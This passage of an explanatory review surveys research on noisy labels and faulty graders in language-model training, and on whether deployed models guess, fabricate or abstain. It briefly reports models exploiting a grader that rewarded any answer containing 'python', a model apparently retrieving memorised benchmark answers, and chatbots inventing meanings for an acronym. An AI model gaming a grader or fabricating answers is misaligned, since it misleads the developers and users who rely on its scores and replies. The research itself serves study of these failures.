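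Ghosh and colleagues also cite counterexamples in which uniform noise reduces accuracy under the log loss. These do not contradict Olmin and Lindsten, who assume a model flexible enough to learn how frequent each label is for each example. A simple model, such as one that can only draw a straight line between two classes, may have to compromise between examples, and noise can move the line.

### Robust losses and calibrated probabilities conflict

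A strictly proper loss is minimized only by predicting the true frequencies of the labels it receives. Label noise changes those frequencies, so it also moves the minimum. A robust loss can keep the same minimum despite the noise, so Olmin and Lindsten conclude that no loss can be both strictly proper and robust. They also prove that symmetric losses do not guarantee calibration, which is a weaker requirement than recovering every true probability. The table compares the best prediction under each loss for emails that may be ambiguous.

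| True probability of a complaint | Log loss, correct labels | Log loss, 20% of labels flipped | Absolute error, with or without flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 74% | 100% |
| 70% | 70% | 62% | 100% |
| 55% | 55% | 53% | 100% |

The last column shows the same flaw as an absolute-error penalty for forecasts, which favours 0 or 100 per cent whatever the odds. Absolute error is the better choice if every email is clearly one thing or the other, because certainty is then justified, but if many emails are ambiguous, it replaces underconfidence with overconfidence. Measuring accuracy would not show the difference, since the top choice is "complaint" in every cell.

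Models also train slowly with the absolute error and often fit the data poorly when there are many labels. Researchers are still looking for better symmetric losses. In *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026) show that subtracting a loss's average over all labels always leaves a symmetric loss. For the log loss, this gives the average of the model's raw scores for all the labels minus its raw score for the given label. Combinations of this loss with the absolute error did well in tests on image datasets.

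### Correcting the loss when the noise is known

A trainer who knows how often each label turns into another can preserve both the model's top choice and its probabilities despite the wrong labels. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways to do this. Both use a table T, whose entry Tᵢⱼ is the chance that an example with true label i has the label j in the training data.

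Their backward correction extends a method that Natarajan and colleagues proposed in 2013 for two labels. It replaces the list of losses ℓ, one for each possible label, with T⁻¹ℓ. Suppose that a share ρ₊ of positive examples have a negative label and a share ρ₋ of negative examples have a positive one. The corrected loss for a positive label is then

[(1 − ρ₋) ℓ(q, +) − ρ₊ ℓ(q, −)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

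If 20 per cent of the labels in each of the two classes are flipped, the corrected loss is 1.33 times the ordinary loss for the given label minus 0.33 times the ordinary loss for the other label. Averaged over the random flips, the corrected loss equals the loss the model would have had with correct labels.

The forward correction instead passes the model's prediction p through the noise before scoring it. For a given label k, the log loss becomes

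−ln(T₁ₖ p₁ + T₂ₖ p₂ + …)

With 20 per cent of labels flipped, the forward correction treats a prediction of 100 per cent as 80 per cent, which is the share of clear complaints labelled as complaints. The model therefore does best by predicting 100 per cent for a clear complaint and 70 per cent for a message that is 70 per cent likely to be a complaint. In tests by Patrini and colleagues, the forward correction worked better than the backward one.

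Both corrections require T, and an error in T makes the model's confidence wrong. If the true noise is 20 per cent but the trainer assumes 10, the model learns to state 87.5 per cent for a clear complaint, so it is still underconfident. If the trainer assumes 30, the model learns to state 80 per cent for a message that has a 70 per cent chance of being a complaint, so it is overconfident.

Patrini and colleagues estimate T from "perfect examples", whose true label is beyond doubt. If an uncorrected model gives an unmistakable complaint an 80 per cent probability of being labelled "complaint", the estimated flip rate for complaints is 20 per cent. This works only if the model predicts the noisy labels with the right confidence. According to *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021), networks are considerably more overconfident about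 noisy labels than about clean ones, which would make the noise look rarer than it is. A single table also cannot describe noise that depends on the example.

Wrong labels also interfere with correcting a model's confidence after training. Trainers often do this by comparing the model's confidence with its accuracy on a separate set of labelled examples. If there are two possible labels and 20 per cent are flipped, a model that is right 95 per cent of the time agrees with only 77 per cent of the labels. Adjusting its confidence to 77 per cent would therefore make it underconfident. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, reports that such adjustments are more sensitive to wrong labels than training is, and corrects them using an estimate of the label noise.

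### Why large networks memorise wrong labels

The guarantees for symmetric and corrected losses assume unlimited data. They compare averages over every example and label that could occur, but a real training set is finite and often has only one label for each example. A large network can memorize those labels, including the wrong ones, until its log loss on them is almost zero.

Toner and Storkey (2023), in *Label Noise*, calculate how far the training loss can fall below the level that label noise makes unavoidable. Suppose there are two labels, each example clearly belongs to one of them, and 40 per cent of the training labels are flipped. A model given the true labels and the noise rate, but no information about which labels had been flipped, would have an average loss of 0.673. A training loss below this is a sign of memorisation. The ordinary log loss can fall to 0 and the forward-corrected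 loss to 0.511. Toner and Storkey therefore train on the absolute difference between the average loss and an estimate of the unavoidable loss, so the updates reverse direction when the average loss falls below the estimate.

Networks usually learn correct labels before wrong ones. In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) trained an image network on CIFAR-10 with 40 per cent of the labels flipped at random. At first the network predicted the true class even for many of the mislabelled images, but it later memorised the wrong labels. Similarly, during fine-tuning, language models learn facts that are new to them more slowly than facts they already know.

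The size of the updates explains the order. Under the log loss, each label pushes the model's prediction with a force proportional to the gap between them. Suppose 20 per cent of labels are wrong and the model gives every true label a probability of 50 per cent. Correct labels push towards the truth with a total force of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and wrong labels push away from it with 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. When the probability reaches 80 per cent, both forces are 0.16 and cancel.

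A model would stop there, hedging as the theory predicts, if it could not tell the wrongly labelled examples from the others. But a large network can tell them apart by incidental details, such as the background of a photograph. Each wrong label now pushes four times as hard as each correct one, and the network learns the wrong labels as exceptions. Liu and colleagues prove that even a linear model goes through both phases if its inputs have almost as many dimensions as there are training examples.

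Memorising wrong labels can turn a model's underconfidence into overconfidence. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) analyses an idealised dataset with exactly one noisy label for every possible input. A model that memorises this dataset is 100 per cent confident everywhere, so its calibration error equals its share of wrong answers. With 20 per cent of labels flipped, a model that was always right but only 80 per cent confident becomes fully confident and wrong 20 per cent of the time.

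Real datasets lie between these extremes, because they contain groups of similar examples. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) argues that when a network memorises the labels of several similar examples, its predictions reproduce the frequencies of those labels. If one of five near-identical complaints has the wrong label, the model may give a sixth an 80 per cent probability of being a complaint.

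### Accuracy and confidence during one training run

In *ProSelfLC*, Wang, Hua and colleagues (2022) tracked both changes in an image network trained with the ordinary log loss on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They replaced some training labels with random wrong ones but kept the test labels correct.

| Wrong training labels | Best test accuracy during training | Test accuracy at the end |
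|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| 20% | 68.4% | 61.9% |
| 40% | 63.0% | 47.6% |
| 60% | 55.9% | 32.2% |

Before the network began to memorise wrong labels, its accuracy was well above its confidence on both test and training images. This underconfidence was greater with 40 per cent label noise than with 20 per cent, and it peaked after about 21,000 of the 39,000 updates, when memorisation began.

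By the end, the network was overconfident on training images with wrong labels and underconfident on those with correct ones. On test images, its average confidence was close to its accuracy. Memorisation had therefore removed most of its underconfidence on test images, mainly by making it less accurate. An average can hide opposite errors on different images, but the result shows that memorising wrong labels does not always make a model greatly overconfident on new examples.

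A symmetric loss does not reliably prevent memorisation. Olmin and Lindsten trained small networks on handwritten digits with up to half the labels wrong. Networks trained with the absolute error, a symmetric loss, seemed to resist the noise when they started from random parameters. When they started from parameters that had already memorised the wrong labels under the log loss, they kept fitting those labels and reached a lower absolute error than the networks that started from random parameters. Those networks had seemed resistant because training got stuck before it found the lower-error solution, which the theory of symmetric losses does not explain.

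### Recent tests on language models

Khan and Misri (2026) directly tested the effect on confidence in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*. They used 2,818 messages to fine-tune Laya, a language model of about 400 million parameters that reads a message and chooses among listed answers, such as which department should handle a ticket. In most runs with wrong labels, those labels were random. In one, each wrong label was the option that models trained on clean data most often confused with the right one. The table gives the results on 1,065 test messages whose labels were left unchanged.

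| Wrong training labels | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 93.5% | +6.6 points |
| 10%, random | 86.7% | 82.1% | −4.6 points |
| 20%, random | 83.5% | 71.2% | −12.3 points |
| 40%, random | 78.1% | 53.8% | −24.3 points |
| 20%, confusable | 79.4% | 72.2% | −7.2 points |

Applying the formula for uniform noise to the clean model's average confidence gives roughly 84, 75 and 57 per cent for the three levels of random noise, only a few points above the measured values. Training made only four passes through the data, which may have been too few for the model to memorise many wrong labels. Part of the drop in confidence may also come from the final calibration step, which used some of the corrupted labels. Each noisy result comes from a single run.

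With 10 per cent noise, the hedging roughly offset the model's original overconfidence, and the calibration error was 6.4 per cent, against 7.0 without noise. Trainers can use label smoothing to produce this hedging deliberately. It lowers the target probability of the correct token from 100 per cent to, say, 90, and spreads the rest evenly over all the tokens. On average this produces the same log loss as uniform noise, but the target never changes and always favours the correct token, so the model has no wrong label to memorise. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that fine-tuning on instructions made open models' calibration markedly worse and that smoothing helped to prevent this, though much less in some settings.

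Accuracy can fall even at noise levels where, in theory, the model's top choice should not change. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes models trained to classify reviews as positive or negative. With 20 per cent of the labels flipped, GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B all stayed above 90 per cent accuracy. With 40 per cent flipped, GPT-2 fell from 91 to 76 per cent, Qwen2 from 94 to 58 per cent, and Llama 2 from 94 to 85 per cent. Unlimited data would have prevented these losses, because fewer than half the labels were wrong.

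When the task follows an exact rule, a model can memorise a few wrong labels with little harm to its predictions on new examples. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained a small language model on 40,000 sums, 5 per cent of which had wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. They measured accuracy on the first digit. By step 4,000, the model gave the correct digit for almost all the sums with wrong labels, although it had never seen their correct answers. After step 5,000 it began to memorise the wrong digits, yet it remained almost perfect on new sums. For about half the memorised sums, the researchers could still read the correct digit from the third of the model's four layers, before the final layer replaced it with the wrong one.

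*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) finds the same pattern in a theoretical analysis of a small network trained on labels from a simpler, weaker one. With abundant data, the student corrects some of its teacher's errors early in training, but further training can make it worse.

Errors that follow a pattern can do more harm than random ones, because a model can learn a consistent error as if it were a rule, while random errors partly cancel out. In Khan and Misri's experiment, confusable labels lowered accuracy by 7.4 points, compared with 3.4 for the same number of random labels. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's technical performance and safety both dropped dramatically after fine-tuning on data that were only 10 per cent incorrect, and that subtle errors were especially harmful.

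## What do wrong rewards do in reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, a grading mistake matters only for answers the model produces, whereas in supervised training a wrong label raises the probability of a particular wrong answer even if the model would never have given it. The grader in reinforcement learning may penalize a right answer or reward a wrong one.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that graders commonly reject right answers and accept wrong ones. In one audit of 226,000 answers that a grader had rejected, 38.5 per cent were right, and most of these differed from the answer key only in language, format or notation. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 per cent of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as the grader rejected 16.2 per cent of right answers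 and accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong ones.

Researchers disagree about the consequences. Some find that models tolerate a lot of grading noise, and others that it ruins training.

### Random grading errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe a grader by a number, J, which is the rate at which it rewards right answers minus the rate at which it rewards wrong ones. J is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for a coin toss, and negative for a grader that rewards wrong answers more often than right ones. On MATH-500, J was about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language-model grader.

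Rad and colleagues assume that each grading error is an independent random event. If p is the share of a model's answers to a question that are wrong, then under GRPO it changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Right answers earn J more than wrong ones on average, and GRPO divides this difference by σ. One factor of p(1 − p) reflects GRPO's need for both right and wrong answers in a group, and the other appears because a probability close to 0 or 1 hardly moves when its log-odds change.

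Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. If J is positive, wrong answers die out and noise only slows training. Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes roughly twice as many steps when J is 0.5. If J is zero, the model drifts without improving, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues call this abrupt change at zero a phase transition. A penalty for moving away from the original model makes the change gradual. The share of wrong answers then settles at an intermediate level that depends on J, so noise lowers final accuracy as well as slowing training.

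They tested the equation by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python programming problems, without a drift penalty, and flipping the correct grades at random. Before this training, the model solved 12.8 per cent of the validation problems.

| J | Wrong answers rewarded | Right answers rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
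| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction changed at zero, as predicted. The claim that noise affects only the speed has less support, because training stopped after 1,410 updates, when the noisy runs were still behind the clean one.

The collapse at −0.1 was also much faster than the equation implies. On a question the model gets right 12.8 per cent of the time, accuracy should at first fall about a fifteenth as fast as it rises with a perfect grader. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model may have written longer answers that ran over the length limit. These answers scored 0 even if they were on the right track, which would have lowered J further.

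At a J of 0.3, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than rejecting right answers. The equation predicts this for a weak model. At 12.8 per cent accuracy, J/σ is 1.56 when the grader rejects 70 per cent of right answers and 0.68 when it rewards 70 per cent of wrong ones. In the first case almost every reward is 0, so σ is small and GRPO magnifies the few nonzero rewards.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that training tolerated errors better when they affected a whole group of answers at once. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 Python problems and reversed every grade in randomly chosen groups. Reversing all the grades in a group reverses all its advantages, so reversing 20 per cent of groups still leaves the average advantage at 60 per cent of its normal size. The final score without noise was 89.0 per cent. It stayed within 1 point of that at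 noise rates up to 20 per cent, and was about 2 points lower at 30 per cent. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty. At 20 per cent noise, the true difference could plausibly be anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Flipping grades one answer at a time lowered the best score during training more than flipping whole groups together. At a noise rate of 10 per cent, that score was 86.4 per cent with individual flips and 89.1 per cent with group flips, compared with 90.0 per cent without noise.

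### Wrong answer keys

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion by studying wrong answer keys. Earlier researchers had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on keys made from its own wrong answers, and its accuracy on MATH-500 was within 5 points of its accuracy after training on correct keys. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these supposedly wrong keys and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the software had failed to recognise an equivalent expression.

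They used GPT-5 Pro to find every valid answer to each problem, and dropped the keys that matched one. This removed 16.4 per cent of the dataset and left 12,769 problems. A model trained on only wrong keys was 9.0 points less accurate on MATH-500 than one trained on correct keys. The gap was 10.0 points on AIME and 8.5 points on AMC, two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded simply for putting an answer in a box. The loss in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10 per cent to 9.8 points at 100 per cent.

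Errors made by human annotators had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions with database queries, and corrected the 372 that contained mistakes. They then trained five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters. Accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original examples than on the corrected ones.

### Do the two results conflict?

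In the experiments by Rad and colleagues, the grader may reject a right answer on one attempt and reward it on the next. A grader with a wrong answer key rejects the right answer every time. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40 per cent of the time, gives the wrong answer in the key 30 per cent of the time, and gives other wrong answers the remaining 30 per cent. The grader rewards none of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, so J is −0.5 for that question.

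If half the questions are like this and the other half have correct keys, the grader rewards 50 per cent of all right answers and 25 per cent of all wrong ones. J is then +0.25 overall, which suggests slow but successful learning, even though training pushes the model towards a wrong answer on half the questions. The two findings are therefore compatible, and Gupta and Joshi reconcile them in much the same way. The errors Zhu and Kang studied are probably closer to those in real training, because the answer keys in BIRD are fixed, as are the rules of most automatic checkers.

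The training records fit this account. The model's average reward was 149 per cent higher with the wrong keys than with the right ones, because the wrong keys matched mistakes it already tended to make. With the wrong keys, its answers also became 5 to 24 per cent shorter than with the right ones.

But a negative J does not explain every result. The equation predicts a collapse when every key is wrong, yet the model was slightly more accurate on new problems than before training. Perhaps the habit of presenting an answer in a box carries over to new problems, while wrong answers to unrelated problems share no rule that the model could generalise. With several attempts at each problem, the trained model solved fewer problems than the untrained one, by up to 6.1 points.

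The results with random keys are harder to explain. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as keys, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. A model's answer will hardly ever match such a key. Even if all 16 answers in a group were different, the group would contain a match at most 1.6 per cent of the time. J is therefore almost exactly zero for nearly every question, and the equation predicts almost no change.

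GRPO's division by the standard deviation may be part of the reason. Suppose 8 of 16 answers agree on the right number and the other 8 are all different. The random key is equally likely to match any of these nine numbers. If it matches the common answer, training makes that answer more likely, and if it matches any of the others, training makes the common answer less likely. Without the division, these effects cancel on average. With it, GRPO gives more weight to matches with answers that appear only once, and the total effect against the common answer is twice as strong as the effect in its favour. Training would then favour scattered answers over the model's consensus, which is usually its best answer. Zhu and Kang did not test this. Another possible reason is that the model learned to give whole numbers even when the answer was a fraction.

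An average can also hide errors that a model can learn to exploit. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Gupta and Joshi tested graders that wrongly rewarded any answer with a particular feature. They report that when the feature was the word "python", accuracy on arithmetic problems fell to 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent under a perfect grader. Such a grader may have a high J at the start of training, because few answers contain the word, but J falls as the model learns to include it.

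### Can random rewards improve a model?

Rulin Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, as Gupta and Joshi recount. The model should have learned nothing from random rewards, because J is zero when a coin toss decides each reward. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test.

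Shao and colleagues suspected that the cause was clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20 per cent of the current probability, a token at 80 per cent can rise to 96 per cent, while one at 1 per cent can rise only to 1.2 per cent. Random updates might therefore strengthen what the model already does most often, which for Qwen includes a useful habit of reasoning in code.

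Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, give good evidence against this. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2 per cent of tokens, and accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. They propose that random rewards do less damage to stronger models because those models produce fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. That could explain why strong models have steadier training curves, but not why they improve, since random rewards give right answers no advantage on average.

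*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers another explanation, that the model had memorised the test. Gupta and Joshi summarise the evidence. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6 per cent of MATH-500 problems from the first 60 per cent of each, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. Only correct rewards produced stable gains on a test without leaked problems.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked inside the model for signs of memorization. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on incorrect rewards, it assigned higher probabilities to the MATH-500 answers but lower probabilities to the text as a whole. In Llama, both probabilities fell. Yan and colleagues could also raise or lower Qwen's accuracy on leaked problems by adjusting particular neurons in its middle layers. These results suggest that the training made memorized answers easier to retrieve.

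Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that random rewards can bring out an ability the model has but rarely uses. They used newly generated arithmetic problems, so memorised answers can't fully account for their results. They compared two versions of OLMo-2 7B, one saved at the end of its main pretraining and the other slightly later, after some training on more carefully chosen text. The earlier version gained 0.6 or 2.9 points on average, and the later one gained 4.5 or 13.7, depending on which version had written the answers used for training. Because both versions trained on identical answers with identical random rewards, the difference must come from the models.

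Results varied widely between runs. When the later version trained on its own fresh answers, its accuracy rose from 13.5 per cent to between 59 and 77.5 per cent in four of eight runs, and the average gain across all eight was 26.8 points. Across twelve versions from this later stage of training, the average change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8.

One would expect such variation from drift. If random rewards happen to reinforce a generally useful behaviour, such as working step by step, accuracy rises on many problems at once. Average accuracy can rise even if the rewards are equally likely to push accuracy up or down. If accuracy starts at 13.5 per cent, adding 3 to the log-odds gives 76 per cent and subtracting 3 gives 0.8 per cent, an average of 38 per cent. A model without the dormant ability would have no such behaviour to reinforce.

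In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens. When the prompts included an instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, accuracy rose from 20.5 per cent to 68.5 per cent in the best run. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23 per cent. The model could not have learned any arithmetic from these prompts, so it must have become better at using what it had already learned. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement may be superficial. For example, the model may have become more reliable at choosing its words.

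### Correcting the rewards

A trainer who knows how often the grader errs can correct for those errors, much as one corrects a supervised loss for known label noise. One method needs only the rate at which the grader rejects right answers. The trainer can estimate this rate by sending about a tenth of the rejected answers to a second model. Gupta and Joshi report that when a grader rejected right answers because of their format, this correction raised accuracy from 20.4 to 31.2 per cent.

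The correction failed on wrong keys, even when Zhu and Kang supplied the true noise rate. With half the keys wrong, the correction and four other variants of GRPO were 3.1 to 7.3 points less accurate than ordinary GRPO with correct keys. A single error rate cannot describe a grader that is always right on some questions and always wrong on others.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, replace suspicious answer keys during training. They noticed that early on, a model improves on questions with wrong keys almost as fast as on questions with correct ones, because what it learns from the correct keys carries over. After a few passes through the data, their method, online label refinement, replaces a question's key with the model's most common answer if that answer has become steadily more frequent and has also been the most common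 one over the training so far.

They tested the method on Qwen3-4B-Base with 800 mathematics problems and two kinds of wrong key. The first kind was text that the model would almost never produce, and the second was a wrong answer taken from the model's current attempts. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests, on which the untrained model averaged 24.8 per cent.

| Share of wrong keys | Unlikely text, GRPO | Unlikely text, with refinement | Model's own errors, GRPO | Model's own errors, with refinement |
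|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 44.9% | 38.2% | 44.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 44.9% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

A wrong answer key that the model never matches gives every answer the same reward, so it mostly wastes training time, but a key made from the model's own errors rewards those errors. When 90 per cent of the keys were made this way, the model ended up worse than before training, unlike with the wrong keys in Zhu and Kang's experiment. Yang and colleagues chose each wrong key from the model's current attempts, so the grader kept rewarding mistakes as the model changed.

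When half the answer keys were the model's own errors, more than 90 per cent of the answers the method selected as keys were right. This accuracy depends on the model being able to work out the right answer. If a question asks for a fact the model doesn't know, its attempts could converge on a fabricated answer, which the method would then use as the key.

### Abstention and confidence under wrong rewards

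None of these experiments measured abstention, fabrication or stated confidence. Rad, Plesner, Yang, Mao and their colleagues measured accuracy or test scores. Zhu and Kang also measured the length of answers. They and Chen and colleagues measured the entropy of the model's choices, which is how widely it spreads its probability. Entropy was 9 per cent lower on average with wrong keys than with correct ones. The model therefore spread its probability less widely, but showing whether it was overconfident would require comparing its confidence with its accuracy. Yan and colleagues came closest to measuring confidence, by measuring the probabilities of memorised answers.

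Random grading errors can change when a model should abstain. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right, and the grader rewards wrong answers at a rate f and right answers at a rate f + J. The grader then accepts the answer with probability f + Jp. If accepted answers earn 1 point, rejected answers lose L points and abstaining earns 0, the model should answer only if f + Jp exceeds L/(1 + L).

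| Cost of a rejected answer, L | Perfect grader | 20% of grades flipped | Language-model grader from MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answer above 50% | Answer above 50% | Answer above 33% |
| 3 | Answer above 75% | Answer above 92% | Answer above 82% |
| 9 | Answer above 90% | Never answer | Never answer |

The lenient language-model grader encourages guessing when the penalty is 1. When the penalty is 9, both imperfect graders make abstaining the best reply to every question, even those the model is certain to get right. A wrong answer key has this effect at any positive penalty, because the right answer always loses points and "I don't know" loses none.

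Random grading errors would also distort the confidence that RLCR rewards, much as flipped labels do in supervised training. If 20 per cent of grades are flipped, a model earns the most reward on average by stating 80 per cent confidence in an answer that is certainly right and 20 per cent in one that is certainly wrong.

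## Do deployed models guess, fabricate or admit failure?

Most of the experiments described so far used small open models and rewards that the researchers chose. The models people use every day are larger, and their developers disclose little about their training. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three of these models what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong (one real meaning is the Production Guild of Great Britain), and none answered "I don't know".

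### Asking a cautious model to guess

Deployed models differ widely in how often they abstain. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 system card compares o4-mini with the more cautious gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA. Kalai and colleagues used this comparison and ran it again for their *Nature* article. They also added a version in which each question came with a note that only correct answers would earn credit, so the model should make its best guess.

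| Model | Told to guess | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | No | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | No | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

The instruction to answer every question hardly affected o4-mini, which was already guessing. With the same instruction, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything and became slightly more accurate than o4-mini. Its lower accuracy without the instruction therefore came from declining to answer more often, not from having less knowledge.

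In the second run, GPT-5-mini answered about 62 percentage points more of the questions, but only about 6 per cent of all questions changed from abstentions to right answers. Roughly 9 per cent of the answers it had withheld would therefore have been right, so abstaining was the better choice if the penalty for an error is more than about a tenth of a point.

GPT-5-mini was still overconfident by a stricter standard, under which a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains. Without the instruction, it was right on only 43 per cent of the questions it chose to answer, so it would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

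### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues call a question an "open rubric" if it tells the model how errors and abstentions will be scored. In February 2026, they tested four leading models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with credits of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 for abstaining. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one 0, so each credit is the confidence above which answering scores better on average than abstaining. The credits are equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points for an error when abstaining scores 0.

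A penalty applied only in training changes the model's parameters and gives it a general tendency to answer or abstain. Unless the model can infer the stakes, it applies the same tendency to a pub quiz and a medical question. When the penalty is stated in the prompt instead, the parameters don't change, and the model has to estimate its chance of being right and compare that with the stated threshold. A test with a stated penalty therefore measures whether the model can adjust its caution on request.

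The researchers also tried a simple way to reduce errors. The model answered each question twice and then judged whether the two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. (When errors carried no penalty, it picked the better answer instead.) In the table, the figure before each arrow is for the model alone and the figure after it is for the model with this check.

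| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Accuracy, told that errors cost nothing | Score with a penalty of 1, not stated | Score with a penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

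A model's accuracy minus its score with a penalty of 1 is its share of wrong answers, and the questions it got neither right nor wrong are its abstentions. When the prompt did not mention scoring, Gemini 3 Pro abstained on about 1 per cent of questions, Grok 4 on 4 per cent, GPT-5 on 7 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5 on about a third. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose by 9 points when it was told that errors carried no penalty, so at least roughly a quarter of the answers it had withheld were right.

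Stating the penalty helped all four models without further training, but checking whether two answers agreed helped GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro more. Conflicting answers are a sign that a model is uncertain, and these two models evidently did not fully use that information when they answered only once.

With one exception among all the comparisons, the models abstained more as the credit for abstaining rose, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75 per cent of the model's answers were right, although it should have answered only when its chance of being right was above 75 per cent. The scores alone don't show whether the models misjudged their chances or judged them correctly and failed to act on the rule.

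The results also show how measuring accuracy can favour guessing even if no reward in training does. The check lowered the accuracy of all four models by 3 to 13 points, so a developer comparing versions by ordinary accuracy would reject it, but would adopt it under an open rubric with no penalty. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmark scores guide choices throughout development, including which data and algorithms to use, so accuracy scores could encourage a model to guess through its developers' decisions.

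The paper acknowledges that the four-model test was not a controlled comparison, since it used default settings and did not equalise costs. Open rubrics are also less realistic than ordinary questions, because people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers.

### How often current models guess

The company Artificial Analysis tests new models on AA-Omniscience, a set of questions about business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced the set in *AA-Omniscience* with 6,000 questions. The current version has 3,000, which models must answer without tools such as web search, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

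The evaluator's own page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't right, including partial answers and abstentions. It can therefore be high for a model that makes few errors. A model with 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones has a rate of 100 per cent, although only 10 per cent of its answers are wrong. Like any count of wrong answers, the rate is also only a rough guide to fabrication.

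The benchmark also has a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The table combines figures from that page with those in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Figures marked with a tilde are calculated from the published ones.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | ~22% | ~10% | ~69% | 46 |
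| Claude Opus 5.5 | ~65% | ~17% | ~17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | ~5% | ~37% | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | ~2% | ~50% | 4% | 46 |

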